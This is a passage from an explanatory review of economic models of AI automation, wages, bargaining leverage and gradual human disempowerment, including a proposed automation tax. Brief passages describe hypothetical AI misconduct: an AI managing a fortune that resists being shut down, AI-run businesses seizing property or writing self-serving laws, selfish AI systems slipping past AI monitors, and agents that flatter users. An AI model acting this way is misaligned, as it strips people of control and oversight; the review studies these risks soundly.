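At 0.6, AI drafts worse than the consultant, but using it still raises output because the consultant can focus on clients. But the consultant has less leverage than before, because the firm could now get 18 without them. If AI drafts very well but still handles clients badly, the consultant becomes more valuable than ever, though that value disappears once AI can handle clients too.

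Gans and Goldfarb conclude that workers' income can rise while automation is only partial. They also warn that measures of AI exposure typically add up the tasks AI could do, which overstates how many workers AI will displace when tasks depend on one another in this way.

Anthropic's staff may be an early example. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, AI agents there were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Human attention had become the bottleneck. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Managers increasingly looked for recruits who had judgment and could work independently, and junior technical positions made up a smaller share of the company's hiring. If a company that has reorganized itself around AI is any guide, the tasks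 that gain value may be ones that beginners are rarely trusted with.

Links between tasks can also speed up automation. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) studies jobs as sequences of steps. When AI does several steps in a row, a person has to check only the final result. Handing over one more step then adds no checking, but it makes a mistake somewhere in the sequence more likely.

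For example, suppose an analyst can fetch some data by hand in 5 minutes. If AI fetches it, the analyst needs 6 minutes to give the instructions and check the result, and AI succeeds 95 percent of the time. Including repeat attempts, that averages 6.3 minutes, so fetching the data by hand is faster. But suppose AI already writes the report that uses the data, which takes the analyst 12 minutes per attempt and succeeds 90 percent of the time. Having AI fetch the data as part of the same request raises the average time from 13.3 minutes to 14.0. That adds only 0.7 minutes, compared with 5 minutes by hand, so the analyst hands over a task that they would do faster than AI if it stood alone.

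Demirer and colleagues find this pattern in data on how people in different occupations use Claude. The steps that AI performs tend to come one after another. AI performs fewer steps in occupations where the steps suited to it are scattered through the workflow. It is also more likely to perform a given step in occupations where it performs the neighboring ones. A language model generated the order of the steps in each occupation, so the results depend on how accurate that order is.

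With chains like these, AI can improve for a while without much effect on jobs, until a longer chain becomes worthwhile and a firm reorganizes many tasks at once. A smooth formula like the one in the layoff trap would miss such a jump. Because such jumps are possible, a few years of little change in employment are weaker evidence of safety than they would be if firms automated one task at a time.

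| Assumption | Model that needs it | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Firms automate more when others do | Banerjee and Wang | Moderate for plans to invest in AI; none for automation in response to a shrinking market |
| Firms use AI to do without workers | Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas; Banerjee and Wang | Moderate for reduced hiring; weak for layoffs |
| Lost wages reduce sales at firms that are choosing whether to automate | Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas; Banerjee and Wang | Indirect, from local job multipliers |
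| Displaced workers recover little of their income | Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas; Banerjee and Wang | Strong for lasting losses; weak for losses as large as the examples need |
| Several firms share each market | Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas | Usually true; AI's effect on concentration is uncertain |
| Firms can automate tasks one by one | Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas | Moderate evidence against it |

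## What do gradual-disempowerment arguments say the economic models leave out?

The economic models treat people only as workers, customers and owners, but people also have influence outside markets. Evidence on wages, sales and market structure therefore can't settle whether they will keep their influence. Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments and cultures have served people partly because they, too, needed people, and that AI could end this need everywhere at once. This argument covers much more than any of the models and is much harder to test.

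### Institutions that needed people

Kulveit and colleagues begin by observing that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, though far from perfectly. People bring about some of this deliberately, for example by voting or boycotting a company. The rest happens because institutions depend on people. A government that wants tax revenue has a reason to educate its workforce, and one that wants a loyal army has a reason not to mistreat its soldiers' families. Even dictators need human police officers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd.

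This protection weakens as institutions find substitutes for people. Competition is only one reason firms look for these substitutes. A firm can copy a trained AI system for the cost of computing power, while a human expert takes years to train. Employers also face minimum wages, payroll taxes and safety rules that have few equivalents for AI.

Expectations about AI can also be self-fulfilling. If students think AI will take over a profession, fewer of them train for it, so employers have fewer people to hire and more reason to use AI. That could be a coordination failure in the strict sense, since the profession might have survived if everyone had expected it to.

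Culture is the least familiar part of the argument. Ideas and customs have always needed people to pass them on, so a movement that destroyed its followers usually died with them. If AI systems write, recommend and consume most content, a harmful idea could keep spreading without healthy human followers.

Losses in one area can then make losses elsewhere harder to resist. A company that profits from replacing workers can spend those profits lobbying against limits on AI. Attempts to protect people can also shift the problem elsewhere. If a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, households can buy what they need, but they depend on a government that no longer depends on their taxes. This objection applies to the basic income that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas would introduce once AI is very cheap. The policy works in their model partly because the government there has no interests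 of its own.

### Richer, with less influence

In relative disempowerment, people stay prosperous while AI systems direct a growing share of the economy. Suppose an economy grows tenfold, but the share of spending that people control falls from 100 percent to 20 percent. People would have twice as much to spend as before, but four-fifths of all spending would serve purposes they didn't choose. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of Indigenous cultures in North America, which in some ways are more vibrant than ever but have little influence within modern states.

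In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet their basic needs in a rich economy, for instance because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. A household would be in this position if its income rose from 100 to 200 while the cost of its necessities rose from 50 to 250.

Absolute disempowerment can show up in economic models as falling real wages or consumption. Relative disempowerment is easier to miss. In Caballero's high-capital state, labor's share of income is the only sign that workers might have lost anything.

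### What the models hold fixed

People who make this argument also object more generally that an economic model's answer can depend on what the economist chooses to hold constant. Most models hold constant who takes part in the economy, what they want and whether their property is safe. This was reasonable for earlier technologies, but advanced AI could change all three.

In the layoff trap, the customers are people, apart from a fixed amount of outside spending. If AI systems, or the businesses that run them, spent half of what firms paid for AI on the sector's own product, each automated task in the worked example would reduce the sector's sales by 0.20 instead of 0.35. The automation rate that maximizes the firms' joint profit would rise from 35 to 50 percent, while the rate under competition among ten firms would rise from 66.5 to 68 percent. The gap between the two rates, which is the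 model's measure of the problem, would shrink from 31.5 points to 18, even though workers would have lost more jobs and firms would need human customers less.

Economists also have to count the competitors, which is difficult if people can copy AI systems, merge them or run thousands at once. *How to Count AIs* (2026) discusses this as a problem for liability law, but it also affects any economic formula that includes the number of firms. If all ten firms let one AI system choose their staffing to maximize their joint profit, they would automate 35 percent of tasks, as a monopolist would. The firms would solve their coordination problem by having the AI system make the decision instead of their managers.

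Preferences can also change. Kulveit and colleagues point out that culture shapes what people want, and AI may increasingly shape culture. Banerjee and Wang assume that customers value work a person has customized or checked, which earns a firm with a full team an extra 15 cents per dollar of market size. If customers got used to automated service, that extra profit might fall to, say, 14 cents when every firm automates. Both equilibria would then exist if AI could displace between 33.7 and 39.2 percent of a team, compared with 35.9 to 39.2 percent in the original model.

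That simple extension makes a coordination failure more likely but also harder to define. If people in the automated city come to prefer its services, their tastes may favor that equilibrium, while people in the high-employment city prefer their own. To call either equilibrium worse, an economist would need a standard that doesn't depend on what people currently want.

Most of the models also assume secure property rights. In Caballero's example, capital earns 5 percent a year while AI spreads, and owners eventually become rich enough to require only 3 percent. If they also believed they had a 3 percent chance each year of losing their property, they would require roughly 6 percent, and the high-capital state could disappear. An economist can easily add this risk to the equation, but explaining its size would take a theory of who controls the courts, the police and property records.

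Firms can run extra copies of an AI system, which weakens the argument from comparative advantage that economists often use to predict that people will keep finding work. The argument is that AI can't do everything at once, so even if it is better at everything, firms gain by leaving some work to people. But if another copy can do an hour's work for 10 cents, an employer won't pay a person more than that for the same work, and may not bother to hire anyone at that price. The layoff trap model can include this possibility without new equations by assuming that displaced workers recover less of their income.

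These problems don't make the models worthless. If a result needed ten independent assumptions, each with a 60 percent chance of being right, all ten would hold only 0.6 percent of the time. But the assumptions may not be independent, and one wrong assumption doesn't necessarily overturn the result. In the examples above, new assumptions changed the size of an effect more often than they reversed it. Kulveit and colleagues' argument has six main claims, and giving each a 60 percent chance would likewise leave the whole argument with a 5 percent chance of being right.

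Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, describe an extreme scenario in which AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, unemployment among cognitive workers approaches 20 percent, and labor receives 45 percent of all income instead of 60. They warn that their framework leaves out political economy and the way lost jobs can reduce demand and lead to more lost jobs. The framework therefore can't test the gradual-disempowerment argument or the layoff trap.

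### What would count against the argument?

In Banerjee and Wang's worked example, we can calculate exactly how far wages would have to fall to rule out the automated state. Kulveit and colleagues give no comparable threshold for how much influence people can lose before the loss becomes irreversible, and they leave that question to future research. They also expect relative disempowerment to look like prosperity, so good economic news wouldn't refute their argument.

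The missing magnitudes matter most for the claim that losses reinforce one another. Suppose AI directly costs people 10 points of influence over the economy and 10 over the state, on some invented scale, and each point lost in one area costs another c points in the other. The total loss in each area is then

10/(1 − c).

If c is 0.5, people lose 20 points in each area, which is bad but stable. If c is 0.9, they lose 100 points. If c is 1 or more, the losses feed on each other until no influence is left. As in Cooper and John's test, feedback leads to collapse only if it is strong enough.

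Losses in one area could even lead people to regain ground in the other. Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse, and neglect organized opposition, social conflict and people's ability to change course when they see a threat. If each point lost in one area led people to win back half a point in the other, c would be −0.5 and the total loss would be about 7 points instead of 10.

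Jedlička somewhat overstates the omission. Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and resist, and answer that protecting one area often leaves another more exposed. They give reasons to expect c to be positive but don't estimate its size. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, projects that human capacity will decay past the point of recovery in 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 with safeguards. These figures come from a simulation, so they are weak evidence about any real government.

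Evidence could contradict some of the argument's claims. For example, the claim about competition would look wrong if firms with close human oversight kept their market share for years after their rivals gave up such oversight.

Kulveit and colleagues cite rentier states, which live on oil or similar revenue, as evidence for the claim about governments. Norway is a partial counterexample because it grew rich on oil and remained a democracy, but it was already a democracy when it found the oil, and it still needs its citizens to work. Norway suggests that strong institutions can survive some loss of the state's dependence on its citizens, which is less reassuring if AI removes nearly all of that dependence.

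*How to Count AIs* replies that people will still be able to vote and regulate AI. Kulveit and colleagues accept that elections may continue but expect them to matter less. A useful test would therefore be whether votes still change policy.

The most important thing to test may be whether people can take back decisions they have delegated to AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment as losing influence along with any realistic means of restoring it, and notes that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping the ability to change the rules. If companies and governments that relied heavily on AI regularly took decisions back when they wanted to, that would be strong evidence against the gradual-disempowerment argument. Failed attempts would support it, particularly if staff no longer had the skills to make the decisions themselves.

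### A borrowed chart

Kulveit and colleagues include one chart of economic outcomes in their paper. It shows wages rising for a while, then collapsing before AI has taken over every task. They describe it as a simplified model inspired by Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). In *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?*, the blogger lydianottingham traces the chart to one of Korinek and Suh's four scenarios. Two of the others end with rising wages.

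Korinek and Suh divide work into tiny tasks that differ in how much computing power a machine needs to do them. Machines take over the simplest tasks first and move on to harder ones at a pace that the model takes as given. Production needs every kind of task, so a shortage of one holds back the rest. People are scarcer than capital, and earn more than it does, as long as

K/L > Φ/(1 − Φ),

where K is the amount of capital, L is the amount of labor and Φ is the share of tasks that machines can do. Once this condition fails, firms use some people for tasks that machines could do equally well, and a unit of labor earns the same as a unit of capital.

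For illustration, suppose there are nine units of capital per worker and an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5, the value Korinek and Suh use in their simulations. With productivity set at 1, output per worker is

Y = 1/(Φ²/9 + (1 − Φ)²).

| Tasks machines can do | Output per worker | Wage | Labor's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.2 | 90% |
| 60% | 5.0 | 4.0 | 80% |
| 70% | 6.9 | 4.3 | 62% |
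| 80% | 9.0 | 3.2 | 36% |
| 90% or more | 10.0 | 1.0 | 10% |

At first, automation raises wages by putting plentiful capital to use. Later it crowds people into so few remaining tasks that labor is no longer scarce. The wage falls by more than three-quarters from its peak and reaches its lowest point while a tenth of tasks still need people. If capital accumulates in the meantime, it can delay or prevent the collapse, so wages depend on whether investment keeps pace with automation.

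The four scenarios differ mainly in how many hard tasks remain:

- **Business as usual.** Human work has no maximum complexity, and machines take over 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year. Output grows by about 2 percent a year, and wages keep rising.
- **Baseline AGI.** There is a maximum, and machines reach it in 20 years. Wages rise slightly and then collapse. This is the scenario behind Kulveit and colleagues' chart.
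- **Aggressive AGI.** Machines reach the maximum in five years, and wages collapse after about three.
- **Bout of automation.** Machines quickly take over many tasks, but a long tail of hard ones remains. Wages collapse, then start to recover around year nine, once enough capital has accumulated.

Korinek and Suh justify the maximum on the grounds that the human brain has finite computing capacity. That is a sensible reason, and the rapid progress of AI makes the assumption easier to accept. But the chart only illustrates what happens if machines can do everything people can, and provides no evidence that they will, or that it will happen within 20 years.

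Nor does an endless supply of harder tasks guarantee that people keep their economic position. With Korinek and Suh's parameters, the long-run outcome depends on how fast machines take over the tasks that remain:

| Remaining tasks automated each year | Wages in the long run | Labor's share in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 9% | Grow as fast as output | Stays above zero |
| 9% to 18% | Grow more slowly than output | Falls to zero |
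| More than 18% | Fall to what capital earns | Falls to zero |

For rates between 9 and 18 percent, Korinek and Suh write that labor's share approaches one. This must be a mistake, since wages in that range grow more slowly than output while the number of workers stays the same. The corrected result is that labor's share approaches zero even though wages rise forever, which is close to a mathematical version of relative disempowerment.

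lydianottingham adds that high wages would themselves encourage firms to automate the remaining tasks. In Korinek and Suh's model, automation advances at the same pace whatever people earn, so the business-as-usual scenario may be too optimistic.

Other additions to the models can make the outlook for wages better or worse. If production also needs something in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, and a tenth of income goes to its owners, wages peak after about 10 years even under business as usual. This resembles the competition for resources in absolute disempowerment. If AI also speeds up research, wages can recover after a collapse and grow rapidly. If society reserved some jobs for people, such as judge or priest, labor might stay scarce enough for wages to keep rising.

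The model contains no coordination failure. One representative household supplies all the labor and owns all the capital, and because no market fails, the outcome is the best that household could achieve. In the baseline AGI scenario, its wages collapse, but the economy it owns eventually grows by 18 percent a year. The chart supports a conclusion about disempowerment only if most people own little capital, or if owning capital doesn't protect them.

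### Counting who can decide

In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report for the research organization RAND, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) try to measure influence more directly. They use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. A coalition is decisive if its members can determine the outcome whenever they agree, and minimal if losing any one member would end that power. They propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

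Suppose a board of five people decides by majority vote. Any three of them can determine the outcome, so there are 10 minimal winning coalitions, all human. If the board adds two AI systems as voting members, a majority becomes four out of seven, and only 5 of the 35 minimal winning coalitions are all human. The people can still outvote the AI systems, but four of the five now have to agree instead of three.

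Moon and Boudreaux call this AI enfranchisement. They distinguish it from human disenfranchisement, where fewer people take part in decisions, and from agenda control, where AI influences which options people see. Agenda control is the hardest to detect. If an AI system draws up a shortlist of three suppliers, the original five-person board still has 10 minimal coalitions, but no majority can choose a supplier that isn't on the list. Counting coalitions reveals this loss only if the analyst treats the shortlist as part of the decision.

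The model also has an end state, in which a single minimal coalition can decide everything. A founder with 51 percent of a company's votes already meets that condition, so it doesn't by itself mean that people have lost power to AI. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might be unable to recover from an end state in which AI is in control. The AI systems might not hand power back, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing AI from many institutions would be costly. These claims about AI and institutions are plausible, but they need their own evidence.

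Boudreaux also suggests tracking how often people overrule AI, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decisions AI handles. But a low override rate is worrying only if it is well below the rate of errors that people could have caught. If an AI system is wrong in 1 percent of cases, for example, careful reviewers should overrule it only about 1 percent of the time.

RAND's model therefore fills part of the gap. It defines a quantity that can rise or fall, so an audit could find that people had kept or regained control of a company's decisions. RAND was still developing such audits in June 2026. But the three measures don't include wages, prices or profits, so they can't predict when competing firms will hand decisions to AI. Banerjee and Wang's model predicts how many firms will automate but not who makes the decisions inside them. Combining the two models would require evidence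 on how staffing affects control, and the two may be only weakly related. A firm could replace a third of its staff with AI and still have only people voting on its board, or it could keep all its staff and let AI write the shortlists.

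## Could people keep leverage through ownership, law or AI agents of their own?

A company's workers can lose the leverage they get from withholding their labor even if its board stays entirely human. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) finds that if AI can do every kind of paid work, labor's share of income approaches zero and wages approach the cost of the computing power that could replace the worker. People would then need another source of leverage. This might be ownership of the AI economy, legal rights, or AI agents that bargain for them. If these fail, people could lose power to AI systems, and most people could also lose it to other people.

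### Wages without leverage

Restrepo assumes that computing power keeps growing and that artificial general intelligence (AGI) can use it to do any work a person does. Under these assumptions, firms eventually use computing power for all the work that has to expand for the economy to keep growing, such as producing energy. Other work, such as live entertainment, doesn't hold back growth, so people may keep some of it.

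Leaving that second kind of work aside, output becomes

Y = A(Q + cH),

where Q is computing power, H is the number of workers, c is the computing power needed to do one worker's job, and A is the output from each unit of computing power. A worker adds only as much as the computing power that could replace them, so the wage is Ac. People in jobs that firms never automate earn even less than their replacement would cost, because at a higher wage firms would automate those jobs too.

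Suppose there are 100 workers, and A and c are both 1:

| Computing power | Output | Wage | Labor's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 1 | 50% |
| 900 | 1,000 | 1 | 10% |
| 9,900 | 10,000 | 1 | 1% |

In this economy, labor's share of income equals the share of output that would be lost if everyone stopped working. Today a general strike would halt most production, although American workers receive only a little over half of national income.

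Restrepo also proves that total wages never fall below their level in an economy without AI. A few workers could move to a zone where nobody uses AI and produce what they did before AI. If they earned less than that outside the zone, moving them there would raise the economy's output, but competitive markets would already have made every such improvement.

This offers limited reassurance because the comparison is with an economy that uses no computing power. Wages could rise far above that level during the transition and then fall back. In the Korinek and Suh example, the wage would be 1 without machines, but it rises to 4.3 and then returns to 1. The proof also assumes that only labor and computing power are scarce. Workers in the AI-free zone would need land and energy, and might have to outbid AI businesses for them. Restrepo replies that people own land too, so their combined income from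 work and land would still rise, but that doesn't help people who own no land.

The model doesn't include a timeline for any of this. Restrepo cites estimates of 10²¹ operations per second for all the world's computers and 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ for a human brain. Computing power would have to grow at least 80,000-fold to match eight billion brains, though AI may need much less computing power than a brain to do the same job.

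### Would owners let competition disempower them?

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson argues that people can lose their wages and still receive the economy's income. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the people who own capital. Competition gives these owners a reason to let AI manage their money, but not to give it away. Even if AI systems did earn wages, people could keep adding copies until pay barely covered the cost of running them, leaving the systems almost nothing to save.

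Davidson agrees that most people could lose economic power, since few of them own much capital, but disputes the further claim that everyone would lose it, including the few dozen people who run the leading AI companies and the most powerful governments. If their AI is aligned, meaning it does what they want, it can warn them about where competition is heading. They are also few enough, and deal with one another often enough, to make agreements and punish anyone who breaks them. The two firms in game one could escape their dilemma the same way. Davidson guesses that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

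In a reply to Davidson, Jan Kulveit, lead author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, gave several reasons why ownership might not protect people. One is that investors can't easily own a share of everything when the economy is changing fast. Beren (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, develops this point by comparing people to the landed aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats owned most capital and controlled politics, yet industrialists overtook them within 100 to 200 years because most growth came from new firms the aristocrats didn't own.

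Beren adds that even small losses can erode existing owners' share of the economy if they continue. If owners lose 1 percent of their share to newcomers in each round of growth, their share halves after 69 rounds. If they lose half each time, only about 3 percent of their original share is left after five rounds. Beren thinks existing owners have historically captured less than half of the value in each round.

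Many people can't invest in the newest firms. When Trammell wrote *Capital in the 22nd Century*, ordinary American savers couldn't buy shares in the AI company xAI through their retirement accounts, but a foreign ruler could invest in it directly.

So far, these are ways of losing out to other people, such as the industrialists and the early investors in AI companies. A reader made this point in response to Matthew Barnett's essay *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy*. The reader argued that commoners gained on aristocrats by earning wages, whereas AI systems would start with nothing and earn only enough to cover their running costs. Barnett answered that AI could come to control wealth in other ways. For example, an AI system that managed a billionaire's fortune might keep pursuing the billionaire's goals after their death and resist anyone who tried to shut it down.

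AI could also gain control of wealth that people still own. Beren notes that shareholders already have little say over managers, who know far more about the business and care more about it than an investor with stakes in hundreds of companies. AI managers would widen that gap. Kulveit compares this to the British tax authority, which still collects revenue in the King's name, though the King no longer decides how to spend it.

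Another reader objected that English kings didn't lose power gradually and peacefully. Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I and drove out James II, and later kings gave way partly because they knew this. The history fits a violent takeover at least as well as a gradual one. It shows that someone can keep a title and an income for centuries after losing control, but not that owners would lose control without a fight.

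Davidson and Kulveit also disagree about governments. Kulveit expects a government's AI to serve the institution, leaving officials to approve whatever it recommends. If it served the president personally, the country would be close to a dictatorship, and other officials and citizens would resist. Davidson asks why officials who were losing control wouldn't notice and change the AI's goals.

Davidson's post also tries to make the best case for the other side. In this scenario, about 20 companies develop leading AI systems, which are slightly misaligned but don't seek power. Owners have to use the systems to compete, even though the systems devote more than 99 percent of what they produce to their own ends. People adopt beliefs that excuse this, and rival countries can't verify one another's promises. Davidson found the scenario more convincing than expected, but still unlikely. It depends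 on misaligned AI and on many decision-makers failing to coordinate, and Davidson expects power to be concentrated among fewer people.

### When money can buy talent

Rudolf Laine shares Kulveit's main worry, that powerful institutions will have less reason to care about people once AI replaces their labor. Laine also argues that people without capital could lose power to those who own it. Today, money doesn't reliably buy results, because talented people are hard to find, hard to judge and often unwilling to work on someone else's project. This is why a small start-up can beat a rich competitor. Once AI can do the work, anyone with enough money can run thousands of copies of the best available researcher. Laine therefore expects existing capital to matter more, and expects the people who own it when AI replaces labor to keep their advantage permanently.

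Saving from wages is one way poorer families catch up. Suppose one family owns 1,000 and another owns 10. Both earn 5 percent a year and reinvest it, and the poorer family also saves 10 a year from its wages. After 30 years, the richer family owns about 6 times as much as the poorer one, down from 100 times. Without wages to save, the gap would stay at 100 times, even if the poorer family could afford to reinvest everything. If the richer family also earned 7 percent because it could invest in private AI companies, the gap would widen to about 176 times.

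In Restrepo's model, people still earn wages, but fast growth could make those wages less useful for catching up. If both families earned returns of 30 percent a year, saving the same 10 would narrow the gap only to about 23 to 1, because the old fortune would grow quickly.

Laine's best case resembles a much richer and more unequal Norway, where everyone lives well but hardly anyone can rise. Most people would be disempowered relative to the human winners, whose own position might not be permanent. Patient families could slowly overtake those that spend more, and *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, raises the possibility that AI will change society so much that property loses its present meaning.

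### Property needs an enforcer

*Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* (Kulveit, 2026) notes that a property right is often just a row in a database, and that it has force because a state is willing and able to enforce it. *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass* (Borretti) describes an imagined country at war that needs privately owned factories. The owners sue, but they have no army and the economy doesn't need them. The state takes their shares, and the same AI systems keep running the factories.

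Davidson asks why this would matter more than it does now, since property already depends on the state. The difference is that a worker who loses their savings can still earn a living, while someone who lives on dividends may have no other income. In Restrepo's model, people could fall back on wages unless AI businesses had bid up the price of land and food.

Barnett is more optimistic about law. Any one person is already helpless against the rest of humanity combined, yet most people don't live in fear of it, because courts and police protect them. Retired people live on pensions and investments without working. Barnett thinks the law could protect people in the same way after AI becomes much more capable than they are.

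The law would protect both people and AIs. *Consider granting AIs freedom* (Barnett, 2024) proposes giving AI systems legal freedoms, so that those with their own goals can pursue them openly and have less reason to deceive people or escape human control. Barnett accepts that people might lose most of their influence, and argues that this could be morally acceptable if it happened peacefully and left them well off. So even if Barnett is right about the law, it would protect people's welfare more than their leverage.

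This plan also conflicts with Davidson's. Davidson expects people to keep most of the wealth partly because AI systems own little or nothing. If AI systems could own property, some might build fortunes, for example by being among the first to run a profitable new kind of business.

Critics object that law rests on power. One said that chimpanzees couldn't have passed a law to keep people out of their forests. Mohseni argues more precisely that a powerful party has a reason to respect another's rights only while continued trade is worth more than what it could take. Suppose an AI-run business earns 10 a year by trading with people and could seize property worth 100, but doing so would end the trade. At a discount rate of 5 percent, the trade is worth 200, so the business leaves the property alone. If the trade earns only 4 a year, it is worth 80, and the business gains more by seizing the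 property.

In a working legal system, others would punish the seizure of people's property. AI-run businesses might support this if they owned property that could be seized next. But they could also write laws that protected their own property and excluded people's. Retired people are safer because most voters expect to retire one day. AI-run businesses have no similar reason to protect people, since they won't become human. If the law still binds AI after people can no longer enforce it, Mohseni argues, either another AI system is enforcing it or the AI has a built-in constraint. In either case, people depend on how well the enforcer or constraint is aligned with them.

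### If everyone has an agent, so do firms

Davidson suggests that many oversight problems could be solved if everyone had an AI agent that represented their political interests. Such agents could also read contracts, compare job offers and help thousands of people organize a strike or boycott.

In the Nash bargaining example, the worker earned 45, which was the outside option of 20 plus half of the surplus of 50. An AI agent that secured 70 percent of the surplus for the worker would raise the wage to 55. If the firm had the better agent and held the worker to 30 percent, the wage would fall to 35. Even a perfect agent, like a union, couldn't get the worker more than the job's output minus what the firm could earn by using AI instead.

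Kulveit thinks personal agents would help but wouldn't settle the competition between people, firms and states. Firms and states would have agents too, and could use far more computing power in each negotiation. A person who sues a large company today faces human lawyers, and sometimes outsmarts them. A cheap agent would have less chance against the best agents a company could buy. A company could also design its agents to share information and pursue one goal, while personal agents would serve people who disagree with one another. Kulveit therefore also wants a state that actively strengthens its citizens' position.

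Agents could also shift power to the companies that provide them. In one of Davidson's scenarios, AI companies stop selling agents that are truthful about certain topics, because the truth makes the companies look bad and customers prefer flattery. People's agents would then not fully represent them, even though the developers could have built better ones.

### What AI can't get elsewhere

A better AI agent is of little use to people who have nothing the other side needs. Mohseni's paper models how much people must be able to withhold or destroy to stay at least as well off as they were before AI. In the model, people and AI are two parties that divide a fixed stock of resources. AI makes the resources more productive, so people can stay as well off with a smaller share. If resources become five times as productive in human hands, a fifth of them is enough.

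Suppose the AI doesn't care about people at all. It will then accept a deal that leaves them better off than before AI only if

x < 1 − θ + γ,

where x is the share of resources people need, θ is the fraction of its full output that the AI could produce without them, and γ is the damage they could do if talks failed, also as a fraction of that output. So 1 − θ measures how much the AI depends on people.

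If people need a fifth of the resources and the AI could produce half its output without them, a deal is possible, because the AI would give up as much as half of the resources to keep their help. If it could produce 90 percent alone, it would give up at most a tenth, which isn't enough unless people could also destroy more than a tenth of its output. That threat weakens as AI becomes more capable, because damage worth 10 is a fifth of an output of 50 but only a hundredth of an output of 1,000.

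Even an AI that couldn't function without people might leave them worse off if it had nearly all the bargaining power. It would give them only enough to keep them working or to match their outside option, whichever was more. If a tenth of the resources was just enough to keep them working, and their outside option was no better, they would end up with about 62 percent of their welfare before AI under the welfare formula Mohseni uses in calculations.

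This result depends on people losing something if talks fail. In Restrepo's proof, workers could always go back to producing as they did before AI, so the AI couldn't leave them worse off than they were then. Mohseni assumes that they couldn't fully go back, for instance because AI had taken the land and energy they needed or outbid them for it. If AI had no use for anything people have, people could keep their old standard of living even without leverage.

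Once AI neither needs people nor fears them, it leaves them better off than before only if it cares about them enough. The weight it puts on their welfare must exceed

κx/(κx + b),

where κ is what the AI can produce with the whole stock of resources and b is people's welfare before AI, about 0.63 in the model's units. If people need a fifth of the resources, the required weight is at least 24 percent when κ is 1, and 97 percent when κ is 100. The exact percentages depend on the units, and the requirement stops rising if the share people need shrinks as fast as AI's capability grows.

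Competition between AI systems makes such care harder to sustain. A system that leaves a fifth of its resources to people will lose ground to one that keeps everything, unless monitors take at least a fifth of the selfish system's resources on average. If they catch it half the time, the penalty must be at least 40 percent of its resources. If the monitors are themselves AI systems, there is a tipping point at which too many have become selfish for the rest to be caught.

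The theorem about suppliers applies directly to workers. Suppose an AI system gains 50 from copper that only one mine can supply. With equal bargaining power, the mine gets 25. If an identical second mine opens and either could supply all the copper, they undercut each other until neither gains anything. Workers who can replace one another are in the same position, so they may have little leverage even when AI depends heavily on human labor, unless they act together, for example through a union.

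Mohseni concludes that leverage belongs to whoever controls what the AI can't get elsewhere. Control of chips and data centers could preserve human leverage for a while, but only for the people who have it. In one computed example, a small group that controls computing and its supply chain stays better off than before AI until the AI hardly needs anyone. This holds even if the AI doesn't care about people. To stay better off, everyone else needs highly aligned AI much earlier.

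If AI remains a tool, the second party in the model is the group of people who control it, and alignment is how much that group cares about everyone else. The same inequality then describes how most people could lose leverage to a few others. Mohseni assumes, but doesn't prove, that AI will depend less on people as it becomes more capable. New tasks that only people can do might keep appearing.

If the assumption is right, people who can still stop the development of more independent AI can trade that power for a binding promise about how it will treat them, but if they wait until AI no longer depends on them, they will have to negotiate from a weaker position.

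## Which policies would correct the failure, and under which model?

A policy that works in one of these models can be useless or harmful in another. For example, game one requires a permanent penalty, while a temporary one is enough in game two. Nobody knows yet which model fits best, so it also matters how much damage a policy would do if the model behind it were wrong.

### A tax on each automated task

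In the layoff trap, firms ignore the sales that their layoffs cost their rivals. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas would charge them for those sales through a Pigouvian tax, which is a tax equal to the harm that an action imposes on others. For each automated task, the firm pays

τ = ℓ(1 − 1/N),

where ℓ is the sector's lost sales per automated task and N is the number of firms. In the example with ten firms and a wage of 1, ℓ is 0.35 and the tax is 0.315. This roughly doubles the cost of an automated task, from 0.3 to 0.615. The firms then automate 35 percent of their tasks instead of 66.5, which is the best rate for their joint profit. Workers' income rises from 53 to 76 percent of its level before AI.

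Firms would still have reason to fight the tax. Each gains 0.012 per task-position from AI without the tax, but with it each pays 0.110 and ends up 0.049 worse off than before AI. If the government returns the revenue to all firms in equal shares, each gains 0.061, but none of it goes to displaced workers.

Suppose the government gives all the revenue to displaced workers instead. They spend part of it, so each layoff does less harm to other firms and the right tax falls to about 0.22. The firms automate 46 percent of tasks, and workers' total income is 78 percent of its old level. Each firm gains about 0.006, half of what it would gain without the tax. A law requiring firms to pay displaced workers 0.22 in severance would have the same effect in this model.

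The tax could do harm if the government set the rate too high. The loss of joint profit grows with the square of the error, so a tax at half the right rate removes three-quarters of the loss, while a tax at twice the right rate leaves the loss as large as it would be with no tax. The right rate depends on how much of their pay displaced workers recover. If they recover 75 percent, as in the Pennsylvania study, rather than 30 percent, the right tax falls from 0.315 to 0.11. A tax of 0.315 would then cause about three times as large a loss as no tax. If displaced workers moved to better-paid jobs, the right policy under the formula would be a subsidy to automation.

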